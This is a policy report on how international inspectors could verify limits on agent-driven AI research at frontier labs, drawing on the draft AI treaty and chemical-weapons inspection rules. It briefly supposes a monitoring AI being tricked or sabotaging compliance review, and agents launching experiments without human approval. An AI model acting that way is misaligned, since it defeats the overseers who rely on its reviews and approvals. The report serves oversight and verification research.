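# On-site inspection of frontier AI labs for restricted automated research

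## What inspectors would check, and where the proposals stand

In an on-site inspection of a frontier AI lab, outsiders acting for the parties to an international agreement would enter the lab, examine its records and question its staff to find out whether it keeps the agreement's limits on research. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek in China. Inspection is one method of verification, which means gaining justified confidence that another party is keeping an agreement. States have long inspected missile factories and chemical plants under such agreements, but inspections of AI research have only been proposed.

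### How AI agents take part in research

An experiment at a frontier lab usually starts with an idea for a better way to train a model. A researcher changes the training code, sends a job to a cluster of AI chips, reads the results and decides what to try next. An AI agent can take over any of these steps. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a job launcher. In automated AI research, which is work on improving AI systems, agents rather than people choose, write or run the experiments.

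Outsiders know only roughly how much of AI research is automated. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, and that several labs report that AI writes most of their new code. They also find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. That finding covers only disclosed systems, and neither the labs nor the leading hardware vendors systematically report how much of the work agents do or how much computing power goes to experiments that agents direct.

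The main argument for limits is that if AI systems improve AI systems, capabilities could grow faster than governments can respond. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) warns that this feedback loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, before anyone knows how to make it safe. The paper also argues that a treaty that capped only computing power would become less effective over time, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. It cites an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 27 units of computation today would take one unit in three years. Agents that speed up the search for better algorithms would shorten that time.

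In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are less sure. They accept that the evidence points towards fully automated AI research but doubt that anyone knows how much it would accelerate capabilities. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harms. They prefer to set danger thresholds in advance and, if a lab crosses one, to give it reasons to move resources out of its riskiest research. They still want governments to pay now for verification technology, since an agreement between rivals who distrust each other would depend on it.

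### The sample rule and the three facts

"Restricted research" here means research that an agreement forbids, or allows only on stated conditions. Which research to restrict is an open question, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) deliberately does not settle it. Inspectors need something more definite, so the examples below use a sample rule invented for this report. Under the sample rule, no AI agent may design or start an experiment aimed at improving a frontier model unless a named person approved that experiment first.

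To decide whether a lab broke a restriction on automated research, an inspector must establish an experiment's purpose, whether a person or an AI agent designed and started it, and whether a named person approved it beforehand.

The purpose of a training run is the hardest thing for inspectors to determine from the hardware. The computation can look the same whether the lab is training a small model to test a method for its next flagship or to use in a modest product. An experiment tracker is software that records the settings, code version, results and owner of each machine-learning run, and the project name in it can be a first clue. The code repository holds the commits, or saved changes, each with its author, time and link to the preceding version. Inspectors can learn the reason for the work from planning documents and staff interviews.

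Inspectors need other records to establish who designed and started the run. A job scheduler, the software that queues work on a computing cluster, records which account submitted a job, when it ran and on what hardware. If an agent works under an employee's account, though, the scheduler will show the employee's name. The inspector then needs the agent transcript to see whether the agent chose the settings and issued the launch command. This transcript is the stored sequence of the agent's instructions, outputs, tool calls and tool results. Because the rule covers agents that "design or start" an experiment, a run designed by an agent is still covered if an engineer launches it by hand.

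To check approval, the inspector looks for an entry that gives the approver's name, the experiment and the time, and compares that time with the start time in the scheduler. The inspector can also interview the approver to test whether they understood what they were approving.

In a hypothetical case, an agent submits a job at 02:14 on a Tuesday to test a new way of ordering training data. The tracker entry ties the run to the lab's next flagship model, and the transcript contains the agent's plan and launch command. An engineer marks the run as approved at 09:30. The lab has broken the sample rule because the approval came about seven hours after the job was submitted. The lab would have complied if the engineer had approved this specific experiment on Monday evening, but not if the approval had been for any data experiments the agent might propose that week. The finding depends on two timestamps,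 both produced by systems the lab runs.

### Declared labs and hidden projects

A routine inspection is a scheduled or expected visit to a declared site. A declared lab has identified itself to the inspectorate and accepted monitoring, so inspectors can learn its systems and compare records between visits. Visits to declared labs cannot find hidden clusters. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit, requested by another state, to a site suspected of a violation. It can reach a hidden project, but only after a whistleblower, an intelligence service or some other source has supplied the address.

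Scher cites a 2025 estimate by Peter Barnett that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips provide. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project trying to push the frontier has to test at scale, where it is easier to detect. Automation makes this less reassuring, because a secret project today needs both chips and rare human experts, but will need only the chips once agents can do the research.

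### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so their draft is the work of advocates. But it is a full treaty text, with articles on research and inspection that are specific enough for a negotiator to critique.

Under the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition as the first members of its Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body does the monitoring. The draft forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and oversight for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be kept in a monitored facility.

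Article VIII deals with research. It restricts four kinds of work:

- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically cut the computation required
- training methods that would let a developer work outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds
- advances in the fabrication of AI chips
- designs for better or more efficient AI chips

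A Research Controls division within the technical body classifies this research as either "prohibited", which each state must prevent, or "controlled", which each state must monitor and open to the division's review. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, is unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

The article restricts topics regardless of who or what does the work, with no special rule for agents. Inspectors under the draft would therefore spend most of their effort checking the purpose of an experiment. Under the sample rule, they would also check authorship and approval.

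Article IX lists methods the division could use to check compliance. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, with the researcher's home state watching for misconduct. The division could track where people with relevant skills work. The two powers could also embed auditors in selected organisations, including former AI labs and projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research.

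Under Article X, any party may request a challenge inspection on credible information, but the inspection requires the Executive Council's approval by consensus. The state concerned then has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected and requesting parties must both accept the inspectors. No party has to admit more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit. Inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement.

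Two features look weak for checking a lab. The first is consensus, which would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own soil unless the Council's voting rules made an exception. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the proposal, gives the inspected state no right of refusal. The second is the 24-hour watch, which suits chips better than files because chips have to be physically carried out. Article X also contains no list of the records inspectors may open.

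The draft is also dated in one respect. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially through their own work, which they counted as a reason monitoring would be easier. They argued that checking that nobody is training a new model is much simpler than checking that an existing model is not doing forbidden research. They warned that the second task could become more expensive, or even impossible, if capabilities kept rising before an agreement took effect. The automation that Sarma and colleagues describe a year later is a step in that direction.

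### The catalogue of 28 mechanisms

Scher returned to the problem in a June 2026 workshop paper, where he builds on the draft and asks how states could verify the research restrictions. He narrows "restricted research" to research that is banned outright. The paper lists 28 mechanisms, grouped by target. Eight of them, including whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and international search warrants, concern covert projects. Twelve apply to declared high-risk organisations, five check how declared chips are used, and three aim to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing their costs and benefits.

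He favours automated methods for declared organisations and ranks AI-assisted code review highest among them. An AI system would screen a lab's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and give inspectors only the findings that bear on compliance. He pairs this with inference monitoring, which applies classifiers to users' and agents' requests to a model and to the model's outputs, to catch AI systems that are reasoning through or coding forbidden experiments. Human reviewers would step in only when the software flagged something.

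Scher acknowledges gaps in both methods. Inspectors would have to know that the right review took place every time, and that the reviewing AI was competent, hard to trick and not sabotaging the process. Many companies already screen their models' traffic for misuse, so they could easily add AI research to the list of forbidden uses, but proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covers everything would be much harder.

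Ordinary record inspection, listed as "Recordkeeping and disclosure on request", ranks tenth of the twelve entries for declared organisations. Scher considers it more palatable and easier to introduce than full-time embedded auditors, which rank second, but weaker as evidence. Pre-registration of research plans ranks seventh and is the entry most similar to the sample rule. If a lab must file each plan in advance, a forbidden experiment suggests either that the authority misclassified the plan or that the lab deliberately evaded the filing duty, so the lab can less plausibly claim an honest accident.

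Inspecting declared facilities may also constrain hidden projects. A covert team that finds a better algorithm on a few chips will want a large cluster to exploit it, and the largest clusters would be monitored. Scher therefore highly values reviewing training runs on those clusters for undeclared methods, though a project with enough secret chips of its own would escape the check.

Scher does not claim that these mechanisms already form a working system. Several, especially chip-use verification, need substantial research first, and some could be used for political repression or industrial spying if states built them carelessly. He remains uncertain about the central question of how easily countries could verify such restrictions, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

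### The diplomatic position in early December 2026

No treaty gives any state or international body the right to inspect a frontier lab for restricted research, and the talks between Washington and Beijing have been about other subjects. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). At the White House that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

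US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the aims of the US-China dialogue on AI in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the coming summit in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

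The summit, on 19 November, lasted about an hour. Bessent announced afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is unclear whether the dialogue also met separately in November. Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. He and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

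The United States is moving ahead with a more limited form of outside scrutiny. On 3 December the White House met six companies that had signed its AI accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and announced dates for carrying it out. By the end of the month, each is due to have formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies hire the auditors themselves, and China is not a party to the accord.

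## Managed access in chemical weapons inspections

The draft agreement of November 2025 takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Convention's negotiators faced a problem much like the one an AI inspectorate would face. Inspectors cannot rule out a hidden nerve-agent line without entering the plant, which may hold commercial or military secrets unrelated to nerve agents. The negotiators settled on managed access, which lets the country that controls the site, or on whose territory it lies, negotiate how much the inspectors see. That country may shield unrelated secrets, but it must then address the suspicion by other means.

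### From the request to the gate

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the timetable. A member state that suspects another of a violation sends a request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that employs the inspectors. The request identifies the state to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of the site, and the suspected violation and the information behind it. The requesting state can withhold the exact location at first, but must supply it in time for the OPCW to notify the inspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry.

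The inspected state cannot refuse an inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope (Bertha, 2021, *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead, whereas under the draft AI agreement it would not, because that agreement requires consensus.

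The requesting state draws a perimeter around the site, at least 10 metres outside any building. The inspected state can accept this perimeter or, within 24 hours of the team's arrival, propose another that contains the whole requested area. It may have good reasons to propose a wider one, but a violator could also do so to gain hiding places. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) includes this among the warnings from a May 2002 workshop, where 28 experts from eight countries worked through an invented inspection. A single perimeter could not enclose an AI lab that rents computers in several countries.

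Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the inspected state must start recording the vehicles that leave the requested perimeter. According to Tucker, the OPCW considers this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". The inspectors take over once they reach the perimeter. They log, photograph and film the traffic, and they may inspect departing vehicles under managed access. Paragraph 30 exempts departing staff and their personal cars from inspection.

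Before the inspectors go in, site staff brief them on the layout, the work done there, the safety rules and the availability of people and records. Part II of the same *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which holds the general rules for all inspections, limits this briefing to three hours. The inspected state can use the briefing to point out what it considers sensitive. The team then writes an initial plan of the areas it wants to see. The inspection may last up to 84 hours, nights included, and the team needs the inspected state's agreement to stay longer.

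### The longest wait

A violator's time to prepare depends on whether the site is a declared one. Articles IV, V and VI of the Convention cover weapons stockpiles, weapons factories and certain industrial chemical plants. At facilities declared under these articles, the inspected state must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of its arrival in the country. The briefing and the discussion of the plan may take three hours more. With the minimum notice, the longest wait is

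12 + 24 + 3 = 39 hours.

At an undeclared site only the general limit applies, which is access within 108 hours of the team's arrival. The longest wait is then

12 + 108 = 120 hours, or five days.

The 108 hours consist of 36 for the inspected state to transport the team and 72 for the two sides to negotiate the perimeter on site. If they still disagree after that, the inspected state's version of the perimeter becomes final.

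Both totals assume that the state first hears of the inspection from the official notice. The experts at the 2002 workshop thought it would probably hear sooner, from a Council member or from the OPCW's preparations. The Convention requires access "as soon as possible" and sets a limit of 108 hours, but Tucker reports that the US Department of Defense considers the full period an absolute right.

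Sites with more dangerous chemicals get less notice of routine visits. The UK government's guide for British companies, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, puts the notice at no less than 24 hours for sites with the most dangerous listed chemicals and no less than 120 hours for ordinary chemical factories. An AI agreement could likewise give the shortest notice to the labs with the most capable agents. The draft's 24 hours for a challenge inspection is already shorter than either of the Convention's limits, but it still leaves ample time to delete job records, which an administrator can do in seconds.

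### What the inspected state may shield and what it owes

Paragraph 48 lists seven measures that the inspected state may use to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and allows others. The table pairs each with an invented counterpart in an AI lab. The last column gives the effect on an inspector checking the sample rule.

| Measure in paragraph 48 | Possible counterpart in an AI lab | Effect on the inspector |
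|---|---|---|
| (a) Remove sensitive papers from offices | Move customer contracts and salary files out of the folders that inspectors will open | Small, unless planning documents that give an experiment's purpose go too |
| (b) Cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment | Cover whiteboards and wall screens that show unreleased products | Small |
| (c) Cover computers and other electronic systems | Cover server racks to hide the chip layout and network design | Small, because the evidence is in the records |
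| (d) Log off computers and switch off data displays | Close the experiment tracker, job scheduler and code repositories | Removes most of the evidence |
| (e) Limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals | Answer only yes or no to a query such as "Did any agent start a job without prior approval?" | The inspector cannot tell a true "no" from a faulty search |
| (f) Random selective access: inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms and contents within a sensitive building | Inspectors choose a set number or percentage of repositories or job records | Can miss violations that sit in a few places |
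| (g) In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to some areas | One inspector reads the training code of an unreleased model in a closed room | Colleagues cannot check that inspector's judgement |

The Chemical Weapons Convention annex balances these rights with duties. Paragraph 41 requires the inspected state to allow the greatest degree of access, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. The state may also protect its national security, but it may not use any of these grounds to conceal a violation. Under paragraph 42, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion another way. Under paragraph 49, it must also make every reasonable effort to show that any object, building or vehicle the inspectors could not fully examine is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting a corner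 of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

The constitutional exception would matter for private labs because in the United States the government must obtain a criminal warrant if a site's owner refuses entry. Tucker adds that a site with several unwilling owners requires a warrant for each. Inspecting a lab that rents its computers from another company could therefore require two warrants.

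Nobody on the site can enforce the duties. Inspectors can only describe a refusal in their report, which must assess how much access and cooperation they received. The workshop's experts expected that a real violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building full of chemical shells, because a reported refusal does less political damage than discovery.

A state can also formally cooperate while revealing very little. In the workshop's scenario, an imaginary country makes the inspectors wait the full 108 hours and then sends home all staff except the manager. Inspectors have a right to interview staff, but only the manager is left to interview. The country opens five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory. It refuses samples from drums of apparent chemical waste and offers treated waste water instead. The inspectors leave with unanswered questions, and the country demands damages.

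### Where the comparison with an AI lab fails

The main evidence in a chemical plant is physical. Inspectors can trace pipes, compare a tank with the stated production and test a wipe from a wall even when every computer in the building is off. In an AI lab, the evidence for the sample rule is mainly in digital records and people's memories. If the lab could log off its computers under paragraph 48(d), it would withhold nearly all the evidence inspectors need.

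The Convention does not clearly guarantee inspectors access to computerised records. Part II lets them examine any records they consider relevant, but Part X takes precedence where the two differ. Tucker notes that the inspected state may limit access to computerised records. He also reports that in 2002 the OPCW recruited no experts in forensic computing, so a team's ability to examine a hard disk depended on what its members happened to know.

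The duties in paragraphs 42 and 49 would still apply to a lab that logged off its systems, but they would be hard to fulfil. The operator of a covered reactor can lift part of the cover, while a lab that closes its experiment tracker can offer only a summary, a witness or another of its own records, all of which are easier to fake than a reactor. An AI agreement would do better to require that the tracker, the scheduler, the repositories, the agent transcripts and the approval records stay readable, and let the lab log off everything else.

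Paragraph 30 causes a similar problem. Its exemption for staff and their cars is tolerable when inspectors are worried about a tanker of nerve agent, but less so when they are worried about documents. The workshop's experts saw nothing to stop a plant from sending incriminating papers out in personal cars. At one trial inspection of a commercial chemical plant, the shift changed while the inspectors were watching the gates. Dozens of vehicles left, and the team could check only the tankers and the large trucks carrying drums. At an AI lab, an engineer could take agent transcripts home on a thumb drive. The exit searches in the draft AI agreement might find the drive, but they would not catch a copy sent over the network.

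The restriction on sample analysis is easier to apply to AI labs, but its faults would carry over too. The OPCW requires "blinding" software on the instrument that identifies chemicals, with five levels of secrecy that the two sides negotiate. At the strictest level, the chemist sees only a yes or a no for the most dangerous listed chemicals, and cannot tell whether a match was exact or partial, or whether the instrument is working. The software also ignores unlisted chemicals, so it would miss a new nerve agent. A yes-or-no query on a lab's records would have the same weaknesses, because inspectors could not check the search and it would miss any kind of violation that its designers had not thought of. The alternative in Tucker is to run the full analysis with the inspected state's representatives in the room. At an AI lab, inspectors would search the records themselves while the lab's staff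 watched.

### Choosing repositories at random

Under random selective access, a lab could offer inspectors a sample of its code in place of all of it. Take an invented lab with 1,000 repositories, ten of which contain experiments that break the sample rule. The inspectors open 100 at random. The chance that they open at least one of the ten is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where N is the number of repositories, K is the number with violations, n is the number that the inspectors open, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a.

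If ten of 1,000 repositories contain violations and inspectors open 100 at random, the first bad repository has a 900 in 1,000 chance of staying closed. If it does, the second has an 899 in 999 chance, and so on down to 891 in 991 for the tenth. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 0.35 of missing all ten, so the inspectors find a violation about 65% of the time. To raise that to 95%, they would have to open 258 repositories, or about 26%.

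The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The list of repositories is complete.
- The draw is random, and the lab cannot predict it.
- Nobody alters a repository before the inspectors open it.
- The inspectors recognise every violation in the repositories they open.

The last assumption is generous. If inspectors recognise the violation in only half of the bad repositories they open, their chance of success falls from 65% to about 40%.

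The lab can also lower the chance of detection. If it keeps all its restricted work in one repository, the chance drops to 10%, and the inspectors would need to open 950 repositories to reach 95%. Paragraph 48 allows the limit to be a percentage or a number. If the limit is fixed at 100, the lab can cut the chance of detection to about 40% by adding 1,000 trivial repositories. A 10% limit prevents this, because the inspectors would then open 200.

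Random choice works best when the things inspected look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Some of the experts in Tucker therefore thought it was the wrong method for the imaginary country's laboratory. If a single room had held the violation, opening five of the 15 rooms at random would have found it only a third of the time. Several of them wanted the inspectors to walk through the whole building with the doors open before choosing their five rooms.

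One repository may hold the company website and another the code that trains the flagship model, so inspectors could start by reading the names, sizes and recent activity of all 1,000. If they correctly set aside 800 as irrelevant, opening 100 of the other 200 would find a violation about 99.9% of the time. A lab could hide a violation by giving its repositories dull names, so inspectors should reserve some of their picks for the repositories they set aside.

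### The British trial inspections

British officials tried out challenge inspections while the Convention was still under negotiation. In June 1989 the minister William Waldegrave presented a programme of trials at military sites to the negotiators in Geneva. He believed no other country had done such work, according to Hansard (1989), the record of the British parliament. By November 1990 the Ministry of Defence had finished six practice inspections over two years at government-owned sites (Hansard, 1990). The officials wanted to know whether Britain could demonstrate compliance and still protect its secrets at sensitive sites. The government had submitted its analysis in July 1990 in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom, 1990).

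John Walker of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office presented lessons from the British trials at the 2002 workshop. The most important one for AI labs is that any building, however sensitive, can allow some form of access if the site prepares carefully and the access is limited. British military sites found ways to let inspectors in, although they had at least as strong a reason to refuse as a lab that might claim its training methods are too valuable for any outsider to see.

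Walker advised sites to be as open as possible wherever they had no secret to protect, because this made them more credible when they did withhold something. Staff who did not know an answer should find it rather than guess, since a wrong guess would look like a lie. In the trials, however, inspectors became suspicious when a site seemed too eager to help, and felt that their hosts were leading them. Walker also recommended using paperwork that the site already kept under domestic law. For an AI lab, the equivalents might be tax claims for research spending or electricity bills, which were not prepared for inspectors.

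He said inspectors should choose a few targets, follow audit trails, look for anomalies and seek independent evidence for whatever the inspected state told them. He also said they should not let their equipment dominate the mission. That advice suits a lab inspection, where a team could easily spend its 84 hours on software problems.

The state that requests an inspection may send an observer to watch it. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer was told to gather intelligence and tried hard to do so. The inspected side confined the observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse it of concealment. An observer from a rival power inside a frontier lab would raise the same fear of spying, with more at stake, because observers do not have the inspectors' duty to safeguard what they learn.

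The trials are encouraging but limited evidence. Walker spoke for a government that wanted to show inspections and secrecy were compatible. Britain ran the trials on its own sites, so they could not show how a hostile government would behave. Tucker adds that the trial inspections by Britain and other countries all used teams of only about ten people, while a large site could require many more; the workshop's scenario used a team of 30.

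### A procedure no state has used

As far as public records show, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. None had done so by 2002, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention and Cuba had accused the United States. Bertha found that by 2021 there had still been only mock exercises. The UK government guide, whose current version dates from 2023 or later, also records that no state has started or received one. The OPCW stays ready to conduct a challenge inspection and reports on its preparations to the Executive Council, most recently in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

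States have nonetheless accused others of using chemical weapons. In November 2026, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible as the next step. During the war in Syria, governments and international bodies likewise set up special investigations outside the Convention's own procedures.

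A government that requests an inspection may have to expose its intelligence sources, and it risks a retaliatory request against its own sites. Requests also become riskier the longer states wait. Bertha argues that disuse raises expectations of the first inspection and guarantees it enormous media attention, so an inconclusive result would damage the whole mechanism. The experts at the 2002 workshop wanted one or two challenge inspections a year, so that each would attract less attention.

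The United States and China would have the same reasons to hold back from requesting inspections, since each has frontier labs that the other could ask to inspect in return. No state has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years the Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force, so the drafters of the AI agreement should worry more about having too few challenge inspections than about capping their number.

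## Resident inspectors with broad access to the lab

Resident inspectors work permanently at a site, so they can inspect it without anyone first making an accusation. A challenge inspection starts with an accusation, and no government has been willing to make a formal one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published in AI Frontiers in August 2026, sets out one plan for putting resident inspectors in AI labs, which it calls whole-lab inspection.

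The United States and China would each send inspectors to the other's frontier labs. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres and read company messages, work logs, code repositories and measurements of chip use. They would see about as much as the lab's own head of information security, but could not change or run anything. Managed access is much narrower because the inspected side negotiates what to shield.

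### How residents would look for automated research

The plan includes four checks on AI systems that do AI research:

- Inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing power and find out whether they serve to raise capabilities.
- They limit how long agents may work without a person.
- They track how much computing power the lab spends on running its own models internally.
- They prevent AI systems from taking high-stakes steps, such as starting a training run or authorising a deployment.

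The last check is close to the sample rule, but inspectors with read-only access can only notice that an agent has started a run. To prevent such runs, a government would have to order the lab to block agents from launching jobs, and the inspectors would check that the block was in place.

Starting with the largest jobs is sensible when time is short, but it would miss the many algorithmic innovations that, by Barnett's estimate, need only a few chips. The third check could catch some of this work, because an agent uses computing power to think up experiments even when the experiments are small. Inspectors would still have to distinguish that use from ordinary coding help.

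Resident inspectors can question staff sooner than visiting inspectors can, while people still remember the answers. For example, a resident might notice that 60 small jobs ran overnight under one engineer's account. The resident could ask her that morning which ones she approved and compare her answer with the approval records. A visiting team might find the same jobs three months later, among thousands of others, after the engineer had left the company.

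Under the plan, the two governments would look for hidden projects by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the computing power at declared sites. Satellite images and electricity use would serve as a further check.

### Whether labs already record enough

The commentary's case depends on its claim that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, to produce training data and help with automation, and constantly save logs of experiments and jobs. If so, a lab could admit inspectors by giving them permission to read these records.

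The claim about jobs and experiments is plausible, since researchers have to keep track of their runs to compare the results. The claim about screens and keystrokes is bolder, and would have to be true of Chinese labs as well as American ones. But labs keep these records for their own purposes, such as allocating computing time and repeating successful experiments. For those purposes, they don't need to record who thought of an experiment or whether anyone approved it before it began. A lab could therefore have a complete log of its jobs that doesn't show whether it broke the sample rule.

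Outsiders have tried once to measure automated research from inside a lab. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen staff interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

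METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure of that figure. Some of the evidence on productivity came from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive as they were unaided. METR also found that people remained in control of the research. It said that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

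METR was estimating a rate of progress. Checking whether an agent started a particular job is a different task, and a good log could be enough for it. But Anthropic's data did not clearly show how much of the research AI was doing, even though the company was cooperating. Existing records are probably enough to confirm that a job ran, but nobody has shown that they can establish who designed it and who approved it.

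### The residents at American nuclear plants

The commentary compares its inspectors to those at nuclear power plants and banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at the country's power reactors since the late 1970s. Its regulations have long required operators to give inspectors an on-site office and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors walk through the plant, read operating and maintenance records, watch tests and question workers.

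A resident inspector who finds a fault at a nuclear plant reports it, and the Commission can then cite the operator, fine it or order the reactor to close. Resident inspectors do not run the plant and cannot personally order a shutdown. Under whole-lab inspection, inspectors likewise observe and governments enforce.

The two roles differ in who employs the inspector. A nuclear resident works for the government that licenses the plant, so an operator who hides records risks losing its licence and being prosecuted. If a lab in San Francisco hid something from a Chinese inspector, China could complain to the US government or leave the agreement, but it could not fine the lab. China also has AI labs that would profit from an American lab's secrets, whereas the Commission has no reactor business.

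### Rivals who inspected each other

Rival states have nonetheless inspected each other for decades. At a research workshop in April 2026, two teams analysed Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. The table shows who carried out the inspections.

| Type of agreement | Mechanisms | Inspectors from another party | Inspectors from an institution |
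|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 61 | 58 (95%) | 3 (5%) |
| Multilateral | 38 | 20 (53%) | 18 (47%) |

The multilateral agreements either set up new institutions, such as the OPCW, or relied on existing ones. An agreement between the United States and China that used American and Chinese inspectors would follow the usual pattern for bilateral agreements. The figures do not show whether the inspections worked, and they give minor and major mechanisms the same weight.

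The nearest precedent for resident inspectors from a rival state is at Votkinsk in Russia, where 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. They watched every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Two hostile powers can evidently tolerate each other's resident inspectors for a long time. But the inspectors at Votkinsk only had to check what came out of the factory, whereas residents at an AI lab would have to read its files.

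Chennery and colleagues also found that, across the whole database, states inspecting each other tended to get in-depth access to particular items, while institutional inspectors more often got access to whole areas. Whole-lab inspection would give a rival's inspectors broad access and also let them read nearly everything, a combination with little precedent in the Uppsala data.

Staffing would also be difficult. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Labs would want to hire any inspector who could follow their code. Governments would therefore have to pay far more than inspectorates do now, or accept resident inspectors who understood less than the people they were watching.

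### The trade-off between assurance and security

The main objection to such broad access comes from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work explains why arms control is so rare. A state must see enough of its rival to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. Two states can agree only if some level of access is enough to judge compliance without being too dangerous to the state being inspected, and often there is no such level.

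An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on military strategy, applies the argument to AI. It explains that the problem is worst when a state cannot monitor its rival from outside and when forbidden and permitted work share the same facilities. Both conditions hold at a frontier lab. Satellite images cannot show who approved an experiment, and the same chips may run a forbidden experiment and then serve customers an hour later.

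The trade-off has blocked agreements before. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake when seismometers could not, but they could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

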